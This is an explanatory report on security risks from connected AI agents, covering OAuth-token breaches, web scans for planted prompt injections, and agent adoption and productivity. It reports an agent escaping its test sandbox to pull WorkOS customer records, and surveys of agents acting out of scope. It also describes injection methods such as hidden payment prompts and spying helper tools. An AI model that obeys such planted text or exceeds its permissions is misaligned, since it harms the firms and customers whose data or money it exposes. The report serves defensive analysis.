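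The intruder took the tokens, entered customers' Salesforce accounts and copied records in bulk. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, lists more than a dozen organisations that confirmed they were affected, including LastPass and HackerOne. Many of the victims are security companies. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that one of them, ReliaQuest, was the first to notice the activity and alert Klue. Salesforce disabled the connection on June 17.

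Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes and salespeople's notes, but no passwords or card numbers. John Snyder, who runs a firm that uses Huntress, told Millward that it looked like "a whole bunch of normal CRM data". That may be right for a single firm, but such data helps a fraudster write a convincing email. Another victim, Jamf, warned its customers to expect messages from people posing as its staff.

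The same people may have carried out all three breaches, or different attackers may have copied a method that worked. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes all three to the criminal group ShinyHunters. But a group calling itself Icarus claimed the Klue breach and sent the extortion emails, and Google had not determined who was behind the Drift thefts when it described them.

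The Gainsight and Klue breaches are included with Drift's because an AI agent's connectors also depend on a vendor storing long-lasting tokens for many customers. Accounts of these breaches do not describe Gainsight or Klue as AI agents. When an agent connects to more systems than a sales tool does, the same break-in gives a thief access to more of them.

### Vercel: an employee's AI tool

The companies in those cases had chosen their vendors. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, was not even a customer of the AI company through which intruders reached it in the spring of 2026. That company, Context.ai, made an AI office suite, and one Vercel employee had signed up for it. The chain was longer than Drift's:

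1. In February 2026, malware that steals passwords infected the computer of a Context.ai employee, who had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox.
2. An intruder got into Context.ai's AWS environment in March and probably took OAuth tokens belonging to its users.
3. One token came from the Vercel employee, who had signed up with a work account and granted the tool "Allow All" permissions. The intruder used it to get into the employee's Google account.
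4. From there the intruder entered the employee's Vercel account and then one of Vercel's internal environments.
5. The intruder decrypted customers' environment variables, the settings that an app reads when it runs. These often include database passwords and keys to other services.

The evidence is weakest for the first step, the infection. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* quotes the security company Hudson Rock, which found the infection in stolen data and said it might explain the break-in. Context.ai had not confirmed this by April 21. Trend Micro later described the infection as the start of the intrusion, without saying that this was uncertain. The evidence for the remaining steps comes from statements by Context.ai and Vercel, and Vercel (2026) confirms the route from Context.ai through the employee's accounts to the variables.

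Context.ai pointed out that Vercel's own settings appeared to have let an employee grant such broad permissions. Context.ai had an interest in sharing the blame, but its point is sound. If Vercel had required an administrator's approval, the administrator would at least have had to consider why an office tool needed access to the whole account. If the employee had granted access to only a single folder, for example, the intruder might have got a few documents and no way into the employee's Vercel account.

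Vercel could also have stopped the attack at its last step. It encrypts all environment variables, and customers could also mark some as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading them back. The intruder got only the unmarked ones. Vercel has since introduced stronger defaults, which will protect customers who never looked at the setting. It found that the breach had affected a limited subset of customers and found no tampering with the software packages it publishes.

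Somebody using the ShinyHunters name offered the stolen data for sale, but the group denied involvement. Based on the attackers' speed, Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected that AI had helped them. Vercel has published nothing to support this.

A small firm is at least as exposed to this kind of chain. A Pennick clerk who wants help drafting replies could use the sales account to sign up for a free AI tool, accept every permission and forget about it. The tool's maker would still hold an access token for the mailbox, but the tool would not be in the owner's inventory of untrusted sources and outward channels.

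| Breach | Systems in order | Where the customer or employer could have cut the chain | Where the vendor could have cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, August 2025 | Salesloft's GitHub, Drift's AWS, customers' Salesforce, keys in support cases | Accept the token only from Drift's network addresses | Keep secrets out of the code and isolate the stored tokens |
| Gainsight, from October 2025 | Gainsight, customers' Salesforce | Accept the token only from Gainsight's addresses | Unclear, because the way in is not public |
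| Vercel, April 2026 | Context.ai, employee's Google account, employee's Vercel account, Vercel environment, customers' variables | Require an administrator to approve broad permissions | Protect staff passwords and stored tokens |
| Klue, June 2026 | Klue's integration system, customers' Salesforce | Restrict network addresses, where the service allows it | Delete the disused credential |

In every case in the table, a token issued for one purpose also worked for someone it was not meant for. Replacing tokens more often would have shortened the thefts, but the one at Cloudflare needed only three minutes.

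### When the attacker uses an agent

In the second half of 2026, news reports began to use "AI breach" for intrusions carried out by the attacker's own AI agent. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes an agent that allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and then reached personal data. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software.

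In neither case is a company's own agent known to have followed an outsider's instructions. They matter here because of speed. The Drift thieves spent days learning their way around Cloudflare's database, and an agent could do that work much faster and for many victims at once. A firm that relies on detecting intruders while they prepare will have less time to do so.

Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reported on November 4 that hackers were also stealing tokens for AI services to run models at the victims' expense. Such a theft becomes a data breach only if the stolen token also gives access to the systems that the agent reads.

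### Accidents without an attacker

Two days after Arghire's report, WorkOS, which makes software that developers build into their own products, gave a new explanation of its breach. It had noticed an unusually high number of queries to its customer database on October 30, traced them to an internal sales tool and removed public access to the tool. After it disclosed the breach on November 2, a security researcher came forward. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), the researcher had been running tests with ARTEX, a program in which AI agents look for weaknesses in computer systems. Although the researcher had never meant the tests to touch WorkOS, one agent left its closed test environment, found the company and retrieved customer records in bulk.

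The agent had first got into the tool on October 25, five days before the bulk retrieval. WorkOS lists four security gaps that let it in. The accident had causes on both sides, because the researcher's test environment failed to contain the agent and a tool with customer records was open to the public.

WorkOS is relying on the researcher's word that this was an accident. ARTEX agents have also taken part in deliberate intrusions, including attacks on South Korean banks, and the logged queries would look much the same in either case. The difference for customers whose records the agent retrieved is what happens to the data next.

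The WorkOS agent had no permission to access the sales tool, and OpenAI's research model had no permission to spend from the wallet it used in June. An agent can also do harm while staying within its permissions. Suppose Pennick's owner asks for a weekly summary of the firm's cash, and the agent posts it in the team chat because staff read summaries there. The freelance fitters, who are guests in the chat, now know the bank balance. The agent was allowed to read the balance and to post in the chat. Nobody stole a token or planted text, so none of the links in the table above would have stopped it.

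Such accidents can follow the same paths counted for attacks, but without an untrusted source. A rule that keeps payment data out of the chat would stop both the mistaken summary and one that an attacker requests through planted text.

Accidents like this are also less likely to become public than the WorkOS case. WorkOS had customers to inform and an outsider who could explain what had happened. If an agent deletes a hundred of Pennick's old orders, the bookkeeper restores them from a backup and complains to the supplier. The lack of published accidents is therefore weak evidence that agents rarely cause them.

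### Whether planted text has caused a breach

None of the investigations into Drift, Gainsight, Klue, Vercel or WorkOS traces the loss to prompt injection. To show that prompt injection caused a loss, an investigator would need the planted text, a record of the agent acting on it, and evidence that an attacker received the data or money. The demonstrations on Copilot, ChatGPT and Agentforce supplied the first two, but the recipient was a researcher.

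The best candidates are the handful of victims that Darktrace counted and the cryptocurrency theft that Spark attributes to a CrowdStrike report. They suggest that the true number is above zero, but neither has an account as detailed as Cloudflare's, which gives the export's start time to the second.

One explanation for the scarcity is that criminals have had easier ways in. A stolen token works until somebody cancels it, and it gives access to all the data its scopes cover. The Drift thieves got the tokens for all their targets in one place. Planted text succeeds against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time. At that rate, an attacker would need about 18,600 independent attempts on average to succeed once at each of 700 firms. Sending that many emails is easy, but the attacker would also have to know which firms use an agent, what it can reach and how it can send data out. Each success might yield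 only what the agent had retrieved for one question.

The breaches support this explanation. The intruders at Klue used a forgotten credential, and those at Context.ai may have got in because an employee wanted game cheats. As long as such openings are common, attackers have little reason to experiment with language models.

The other explanation is that thefts by planted text happen but leave few traces. They would be harder to detect than the Drift thefts, in which the thieves connected from the wrong address, so Okta could block them and Cloudflare could identify them in its logs. A misled agent connects from its usual address with its usual software. The vendor would not see a break-in on its servers and would have no list of victims to notify. Cloudflare learned of its loss only because Salesforce and Salesloft had seen the same activity at many customers, a pattern that an attacker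 who misleads one firm's agent does not leave.

Nobody has measured how often investigators recognise an attack of this kind, so it is unclear how many thefts the few known cases represent. Four public cases would imply about 200 thefts if investigators traced one in fifty, but only eight if they traced half.

Extortionists, though, tell their victims about the theft. Icarus emailed its victims within days of the Klue breach and set them a deadline. If criminals had been using planted text to steal customer databases for ransom on a large scale, some victims would have received such demands and investigated. The lack of such cases is therefore evidence that this is still rare. It is much weaker evidence about thefts that nobody announces, such as a redirected invoice that the bank records as ordinary fraud, or a price list that a competitor reads in secret.

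Attacks through agents are probably scarce mainly because thieves have easier routes, at least for large thefts, but those routes can close. If more firms restrict where their tokens work, as Okta did, stolen tokens will become less useful and thieves will have more reason to target agents that already connect from approved addresses. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were already developing tools to exploit agents.

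## Scans of the web and of deployed connectors

Investigators have traced hardly any losses to instructions planted for AI agents, but the instructions themselves are easier to search for. Researchers have scanned public web pages for them, and public directories for connectors that an attacker could misuse. These scans count opportunities for attack, since a planted instruction does no harm until an agent with useful permissions reads and follows it.

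### One page in 124,000

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million sites for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. They used October 2025 data from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then checked the matches, because the same phrases appear in articles that explain the attack. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections, found on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

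The researchers added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, which are search engines for machines connected to the internet. Those searches returned only pages that already contained the phrases, so they help to describe injections but not to estimate how common they are. The researchers sorted all 15,387 by aim, and gave some of them more than one:

| Aim of the planted text | Injections | Example |
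|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI model or spoil its output | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protect the site's content | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | Include a telltale word in a form |
| Change the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | Ignore the user and do something else |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
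| Steal data | 13 | Reveal a secret |

Website owners wrote much of this text in response to programs that copy their pages. Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl data. People who supplied content, such as job advertisements, had placed 17.6%, and visitors had placed only 1.8%, for example in comments. Visitors matter most to Pennick, because a stranger who fills in its contact form is also writing on someone else's system.

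Promotional text can cost a firm money even when no data is stolen. If Pennick asked an agent to compare tile suppliers, a planted line could move a poor supplier up the list. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine targeted the model's hidden instructions and four targeted other secrets. The study classes another 157 injections as disruption, such as a command to delete a database table.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models would obey injections by giving 100 different ones to 13 models in four page formats and asking for a summary each time. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs (about 1.6%). The rate was 3.9% when the models received only the page's plain text, and 1.1% when they received its code, which often shows that the text is invisible to human readers. The rate for the full server response was 0.2%, but this is misleadingly low because a quarter of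 those runs failed, mostly when the input was too long. In six runs, a model warned about the injection but still obeyed it.

The models had no tools in this test, so a model that obeyed could only write a bad summary. The result does not show whether the same model would have sent an email or made a payment.

### Pranks and thefts

Google also searched Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots contain two to three billion pages each. It looked for known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and had people check the results. Many of the injections were pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Others told assistants to recommend a business or tried to keep them away. One sent assistants to a page that never finished loading.

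Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, and most looked like experiments by individual site owners. It saw few of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. But detections of malicious activity rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

That 32% rise is hard to interpret because Google did not publish the counts, which could have gone from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The size of the archive could also matter, since a snapshot of three billion pages is 50% larger than one of two billion, and Google does not mention adjusting for this. The figure supports Google's conclusion that interest is growing, but it can't be used to estimate how many thieves are active.

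*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani of the security company Forcepoint, examines ten individual cases. Two were written to obtain money, one through a $5,000 PayPal transfer and the other through a donation link. One was written to obtain a secret key, one to delete files, and one to send the agent to a site's administration page. The other five were written to block answers, attract visitors, claim credit or insert nonsense, such as repeated mentions of cows.

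Sewani treats the cases as proof that attackers are using prompt injection, but documents no agent that obeyed the injected instructions. Some of the ten cases look less threatening than their labels suggest. The request for a key came with an order not to reveal "the flag", the term for the prize in hacking contests, so the page may have been part of a contest. A comment beside one of the blocking attempts called it "AI funnies". Sewani reads that as a disguise, but it may have been a joke.

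### Pages that ask an agent to pay

In July 2026, Mascellino reported that the security company Zscaler had found a more convincing attempt at theft. A site posed as documentation for a piece of programming software. In hidden text, the attacker told AI agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, and gave a card payment link and a cryptocurrency address. The attacker had also filled the page with search terms so that agents looking for help with the software would find it. Zscaler traced ten such sites to one GitHub account.

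Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in a closed environment. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Charging a small amount makes sense for a thief because it can avoid review. At Pennick, only payments above €1,000 need the owner's approval, so a $3 charge would go through without anyone looking at it.

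The attacker's cryptocurrency address had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested. Zscaler suspects that the attacker had used the address in earlier scams. The page also offered the fake licence to human programmers, so even a $3 payment would not prove that an agent had fallen for the scam.

A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told AI models to rank it as the official one. Such promotion can serve theft, because a fake financial site needs visitors before it can defraud them. None of the 26 models was fooled when it could compare the fake with the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. A firm can apply this result by giving its agent the verified addresses of its bank and suppliers instead of letting it search for them.

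### What a search for phrases misses

If Pennick's agent opened 100 random web pages a day, it would meet an injection about once in 3.4 years at the rate in Common Crawl, and an attempt at data theft about once in 4,000 years if the aims were distributed as in the table. But agents don't open pages at random. Zscaler's attacker had prepared a page for agents with one particular problem, and an agent with that problem might find it on the first search.

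Scans also find crude attacks most easily. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their list of phrases could miss disguised wording, other languages and text inside images, and that a site could show its instructions only to AI agents. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes web injections found through the company's own monitoring, some of which were disguised, according to Khodayari and colleagues. Google began by searching for well-known phrases, which may partly explain its finding that attackers lack sophistication.

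The attacks that worked best in controlled tests would be especially hard to find this way. A search for commands to ignore earlier instructions would not find the false notice of Azul Norte's new bank account or the approvals that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian invented.

Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, including every inbox. Leaving out inboxes matters because the sender of an email chooses who receives it. The invoices that Sublime Security found went mostly to financial controllers, whereas a thief who plants text on a web page has to wait for a suitable agent to read it. The rate for inboxes could be far higher or lower than one in 124,000, and only mail providers or security companies that scan their customers' mail could measure it.

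### Injection tools for sale

The email-security company Proofpoint reports in *Notes from Underground* that criminal sellers on closed forums are developing, refining and advertising tools for this kind of attack. The company expected attackers to use calendar invitations and malicious online advertisements in the following months. Tarre (2026) wrote on July 30 in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* that discussions on these forums had moved beyond theory.

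Underhill (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that services for creating malicious emails and PDF files start at about $150 a month. At that price, one diverted €6,200 payment from Pennick would cover more than three years of the subscription. Buyers would not need to know how to write an injection, but they would still need targets whose agents could make payments or send files. Proofpoint also documented tests of a PDF meant to make an agent find spreadsheets and send them out.

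An advertisement shows that a seller expects customers, but not that the tool works, and sellers have an incentive to exaggerate. According to Underhill's November update, several techniques were still experimental at the time of Proofpoint's research, and the company had not established that attackers were using them widely. Sublime saw the invoices with hidden instructions about three months later. The timing is consistent with a growing trade in such tools, but no published evidence links those emails to a product sold on the forums.

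### Connectors that are harmless alone

The effect of planted text depends on which tools the agent can use. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,360 MCP connectors with 12,230 tools for the three abilities that make up a theft path. They collected the connectors from two public directories and an open list.

A language model first classified each tool from its description, and three reviewers checked the labels. This left 5,666 tools that might have at least one of the abilities. The researchers then had an agent try to use them, and counted a tool only if the record of the attempt showed it worked. That confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of all those classified, on 370 connectors.

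| Ability | Confirmed tools | Connectors |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

A reviewer who judged each connector separately would find only two that supplied a complete path, but combinations that supply one are much more common. Ten connectors picked at random from this collection have about a 21% chance of having all three abilities between them, and twenty have about a 60% chance. Real firms choose connectors because they need them, and an agent that answers customers' emails needs all three abilities from the start.

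Zhao and colleagues tested ten chains, each with one tool for each ability, and made ten attempts per chain. They emphasise that nine of the chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The most successful chain worked eight times. It used three tools to fetch a web page, read a local file and email the contents through Gmail, which none of them could have done alone. The one chain that never worked combined a web reader, a work planner and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. The researchers suspect it failed because there was no natural reason for the model to use these tools together.

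They then tried the Gmail chain with other models in five programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75 attempts, and DeepSeek R1 in 45 of 60. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked nothing in 75 attempts each, which is still consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 4%. The researchers used three fixed styles of planted text instead of tailoring the attack to each model. They also set the programs to act without asking the user. The results still agree with Wang and colleagues' finding that much depends on the model.

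The sample differs from what a firm like Pennick would install. It includes only connectors that a programmer can download and run as a ready-made package, so it probably leaves out many that vendors run on their own servers. About 30% of the connectors required an outside account that the researchers could not easily get, such as one that needed a credit card or a company login, so the confirmed count is probably too low even for this sample. Many of these connectors are probably for paid business software.

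The labels may also hide some overlap. Pennick's mailbox counted as both an untrusted source and a private store. Zhao and colleagues confirmed only 11 tools with both abilities among more than 12,000, although 54 of the connectors were for email and other communication. If they had given both labels to every tool that opens an inbox, they would probably have found more overlap.

### A tool that spies on other tools

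Zhao and colleagues' attacks used only benign connectors. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Liao and Cui, 2025) examines attacks by one malicious tool among benign ones. The malicious tool's description can present it as a helper for a popular tool. The model then calls it just before or after the popular tool and passes it the data for the task.

Their example is a tool for searching YouTube that needs its input in a particular format. A second, malicious tool prepares that input as advertised, but it can also change the search or copy it to an outside server. If Pennick installed a tool described as tidying customers' addresses before a refund, the agent might give it the name and address of every customer who returned a tile. The tool would not need permission to open the customer database, because the agent would send it the records.

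Li and colleagues built a program that wrote malicious helpers and tested them against 66 tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two popular kits for building agents. For at least 75% of the tools, the agent called the malicious helper as part of the task. Among those tools, the helper could collect data from 72% and corrupt the data of 68%, each a little over half of all the tools tested. Four existing kinds of protection did not stop the attacks.

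The 75% is the share of legitimate tools that a malicious one could exploit. Li and colleagues created all the malicious tools themselves. A firm is exposed only if someone installs such a tool, so the risk depends on how many are in circulation and how carefully people choose their tools.

### Malicious add-ons in public collections

In a report published on July 8, the antivirus company ESET identified tens of thousands of suspicious AI toolsets in public collections and thousands that were malicious, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026). ESET also found a significant rise in recent months.

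These figures count what people have published, not what they have installed. A thousand copies of a malicious add-on that nobody downloads would do less harm than a single popular one. "Suspicious" is also a loose category, and not every suspicious toolset should be treated as an attack. Although ESET used a different method, most of the add-on combinations that Wang and colleagues' scanner flagged posed no real risk.

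The person who chooses a personal agent's add-ons is often the only one who checks them. A Pennick clerk might install an add-on that promises to sort the inbox, and it would then have the same access as the agent. The owner could list every connector the firm had approved and still miss this one.

An agent can also find harmful software even when nobody has chosen an add-on. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported in August 2026 that researchers had found references to unclaimed names on 120 domains, in the llms.txt files that websites publish to guide AI models. An attacker who claimed one of those names could put malware where the file tells agents to look. This resembles the expired domain in ForcedLeak. Website owners can find such references by checking whether every name in the file still belongs to someone they trust.

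## How widely firms connect agents, and what they gain

How many firms are exposed to planted text depends on how many have connected an agent to their business systems, but none of the surveys below counts such agents directly. Statistics offices survey large samples of firms, but mostly ask about AI in general. Surveys about agents often come from companies that sell agents or ways to secure them.

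### From AI in general to agents

In Germany, 37% of firms with at least ten employees use AI in 2026, up from 26% in 2025, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Britain's statistics office, the ONS, put AI use among firms of that size at 35% in June. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that 59% of Finnish firms have a customer database and 85% use cloud services, so most firms there already have systems that an agent could connect.

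The American figure looks much lower, partly because it includes very small firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to a US Census Bureau survey with a response rate of around 10%. It found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. The figure rises to 32% when weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more. Surveys of senior executives give much higher figures, such as the 78% of US firms that the ONS quotes for comparison.

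DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a survey for Britain's technology ministry, is unusual in asking about agents separately. Interviewers phoned 3,500 private firms with at least five employees between February and May 2025. They found that 16% used AI and that 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1.1% of all firms. The share has surely risen since. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) is more recent but harder to use. It reports that 28.2% of firms with AI, or about 5.4% of all firms, used "virtual agents or chat bots", a category that could include both a chatbot that gives opening hours and an agent that issues refunds.

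McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 about their organisations' progress with agents that plan and carry out multi-step work. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of those at organisations with revenue above $1 billion said their organisations were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives the breakdown by function: 12% in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering. No other function had a higher figure, so agents that handle customers or money are rarer than the 40% suggests.

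Companies closer to the agent business report higher adoption. CrewAI, which sells software for building agents, surveyed 500 senior executives. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that 65% said their organisations already used agents and 81% described adoption as fully scaled or expanding. Unless the 81% covers only those whose organisations used agents, at least 16% of the executives described adoption this way without saying their organisations used agents.

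Survey estimates of agent adoption can also vary sharply within months. PYMNTS's *Enterprises Rapidly Adopt Agentic AI After Months of Caution* reports that adoption among services companies, counting pilots, rose from 4.3% in August 2025 to 25% three months later. Some of that increase may be real, but a small sample or a looser definition of an agent could produce the same jump.

AI companies could measure how widely firms connect agents better than any survey, because their systems hold the tokens for the accounts each customer has connected. According to *The EU's next chapter in AI is agentic* (Hale, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agent use was rising across Europe but was still behind other markets. A count of connected mailboxes and payment accounts would be more useful for judging the risk.

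### Agents that nobody has listed

Official surveys give a rough lower limit on AI use that firms have not formally adopted. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers use AI for their tasks in 23% of US firms, while 18% of firms use it in a business function. So in at least 5% of firms, staff use AI although the firm reports no use in a business function. The true share is probably higher, because some firms adopt AI without their workers using it for tasks, and because the person who fills in the survey may not know about colleagues' AI use. DSIT acknowledges that its survey cannot detect unapproved use, since interviewers spoke to the person in charge of technology.

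Most of this unapproved use probably involves little access. Bonney and colleagues found that writing and editing is the most common task, at 85%, followed by searching for information and analysing documents. The official figures don't separate a Pennick clerk who pastes a paragraph into a chatbot, disclosing only that paragraph, from the Vercel employee who accepted "Allow All" and opened a whole work account.

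Cawley (2026), in *Almost all AI tools are now running with no oversight from IT*, gives a more alarming picture, but the figure measures the share of tools rather than how much each is used. If Pennick's thirty employees each tried three different AI tools once, with no overlap, and all used one approved agent every day, 90 of the firm's 91 tools would lack oversight. Any of those 90 that had kept an access token would still be a risk. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, warns that dormant agents retain their credentials. An intruder got into Klue through an abandoned test connection that had kept its credentials.

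The ONS found that larger firms were much more likely than small ones to be unsure how extensively they used AI and how many of their employees used it. A firm that doesn't know these things is unlikely to have a list of its agents' permissions.

In an industry survey reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), only 49% of organisations can audit every action their agents take, while 70% let agents act without human sign-off. By contrast, *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that only 2% of small and mid-sized firms in a European Commission survey fully automated decisions. The gap probably arises because the surveys describe different firms and different actions. For example, few managers would call it an automated decision when an agent files a support ticket without sign-off.

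The wording of questions matters as much in other surveys. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, few of whom would be likely to call their controls perfect. The research firm EMA found that 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*), which could mean opening an unnecessary file or paying the wrong supplier. Even so, the finding supports the suspicion that accidents are far more common than the few published cases suggest.

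In February 2026 Arkose Labs, which sells protection against online fraud, surveyed 300 business leaders. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports that 97% expected a serious security or fraud incident driven by an AI agent within a year. That looks too pessimistic given how few victims of prompt injection have been confirmed, although "driven by an agent" also covers attackers who use agents. Some incidents may also never be counted publicly, because only 26% of the leaders were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused one.

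### Time saved on email

The benefits of AI at work are easier to measure than the number of agents, because a firm can give a tool to some workers and not others. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft 365 Copilot this way at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half of the 7,137 workers received access, and Microsoft's software recorded how long everyone spent on email, documents and meetings. Microsoft sells Copilot and employs three of the four researchers, but random assignment and automatic records are less open to wishful thinking than a questionnaire is.

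Workers offered Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, from a starting average of 11.7 hours. Many of them hardly used it. To estimate the effect on regular users, the paper's May 2025 version in essence divides the average saving by the share of workers whom the offer turned into regular users:

saving per regular user = 1.3 hours / 0.36 ≈ 3.6 hours.

The 0.36 share follows from the two published figures. This method attributes the whole saving to people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks, so it overstates their gain if occasional users also saved time. A revised version reports a saving of two hours a week for the 80% who used Copilot.

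The trial found no change in time spent in meetings and no significant rise in the number of documents people wrote. Workers got through their email faster but did not visibly take on new work.

Summarising and drafting email requires access to the mailbox, and the employee still sends the messages. This is much less access than an agent needs to issue refunds, though EchoLeak showed that it still carries risk. Dillon and colleagues tested the whole product, so their result does not show how much of the saving would remain if Copilot had access to only the mailbox.

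### An agent that serves the customer

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran on its Taobao marketplace in August 2024. For 17 days, 302 customer service workers supervised an agent that handled standard enquiries instead of only drafting replies, while 345 others worked without it. Those supervising it could take over at any time, and a monitoring program passed chats to them when it detected trouble.

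Across all 680,676 chats in the study, the agent shortened the average chat by 3.2%, or about 15 seconds, without a significant change in customer ratings or repeat contacts. Only about 6% of chats were standard enough for the agent. Those became 16.8% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The remaining chats, which people handled without the agent, became 1.8% shorter and received slightly better ratings, because workers with less to do switched between customers less often. Weighting the two effects by the number of chats suggests that well over half of the total time saved came from chats handled without the agent.

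Wang and colleagues then compared the agent's chats with similar ones that people had handled alone:

| How the agent's chat went | Share of its chats | Change in length | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 |
| Program passed on a technical problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | None detected |
| Worker chose to step in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 |
| Program detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 |

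The agent saved time only when no person had to join the chat. Customers whose chats it finished alone were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so it apparently solved their problems about as well as a person would have. However, they liked the experience less. Models have improved a lot since August 2024, so the agent's share of chats and its ratings might both be higher today.

The workers in the control group had no agent, so the trial measures the value of the whole arrangement. To measure the value of the agent's freedom to act, Alibaba would have had to compare the agent with a version that could only suggest replies. An earlier Alibaba trial, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), tested an assistant for human staff. But it involved 5,940 workers in their first year, in a different season and with different software, so the difference between the two results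 would not isolate the value of that freedom.

Managers' estimates suggest that such savings have been slow to show up in company accounts. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% saw any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. DSIT found that 77% of British firms using AI had seen no change in revenue. US finance executives also report higher labour productivity and little sign of job losses, according to the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026). These answers cover all kinds of AI, not just agents, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

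### Tests of useful work across applications

Researchers also test how many ordinary tasks an agent can finish without attacking it. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) introduced Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks that span 32 applications and take about 27 turns each on average. In October 2025 the best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, completed 38.6% of them. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, so that score is a baseline for measuring progress, not an estimate of what a firm can expect now. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) has 1,000 tasks on 36 real MCP connectors. It also gives the agent plausible tools that the task does not need, as a firm with many connectors would.

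Toolathlon's requests are often vague, to imitate the way people write. An agent is more useful if it can fill in missing details well, but the attacks in AgentRedBench also exploited details missing from requests.

Researchers could adapt either benchmark to test how much access helps an agent, which the existing scores don't measure. They would run the tasks with every permission, then remove permission to send mail, edit records or make payments, and count how many tasks the agent could still finish or prepare for a person.

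### What the last permission adds

At Pennick, the jobs with the best evidence of a benefit need the least access. The path counts use the same method as before.

| Job | Access | Possible paths | Nearest measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve a reply that a clerk pastes in | None | 0 | Common use, but no time saving measured in these trials |
| Summarise the inbox and draft replies | Read mail | 0, or 1 if answers can load images | 1.3 hours a week per worker offered Copilot |
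| Answer questions about orders | Read mail and customer records, send mail | 4 | Alibaba's agent: shorter chats, lower ratings |
| Settle a refund from complaint to payment | All four systems | 16 for theft, 2 for payment | None |

No trial appears to have measured the last job, or to have separated the value of letting an agent read in one system from the value of letting it write in another. The gain could be large, but the relevant comparison for a firm is between an agent that completes the refund and one that only prepares it.

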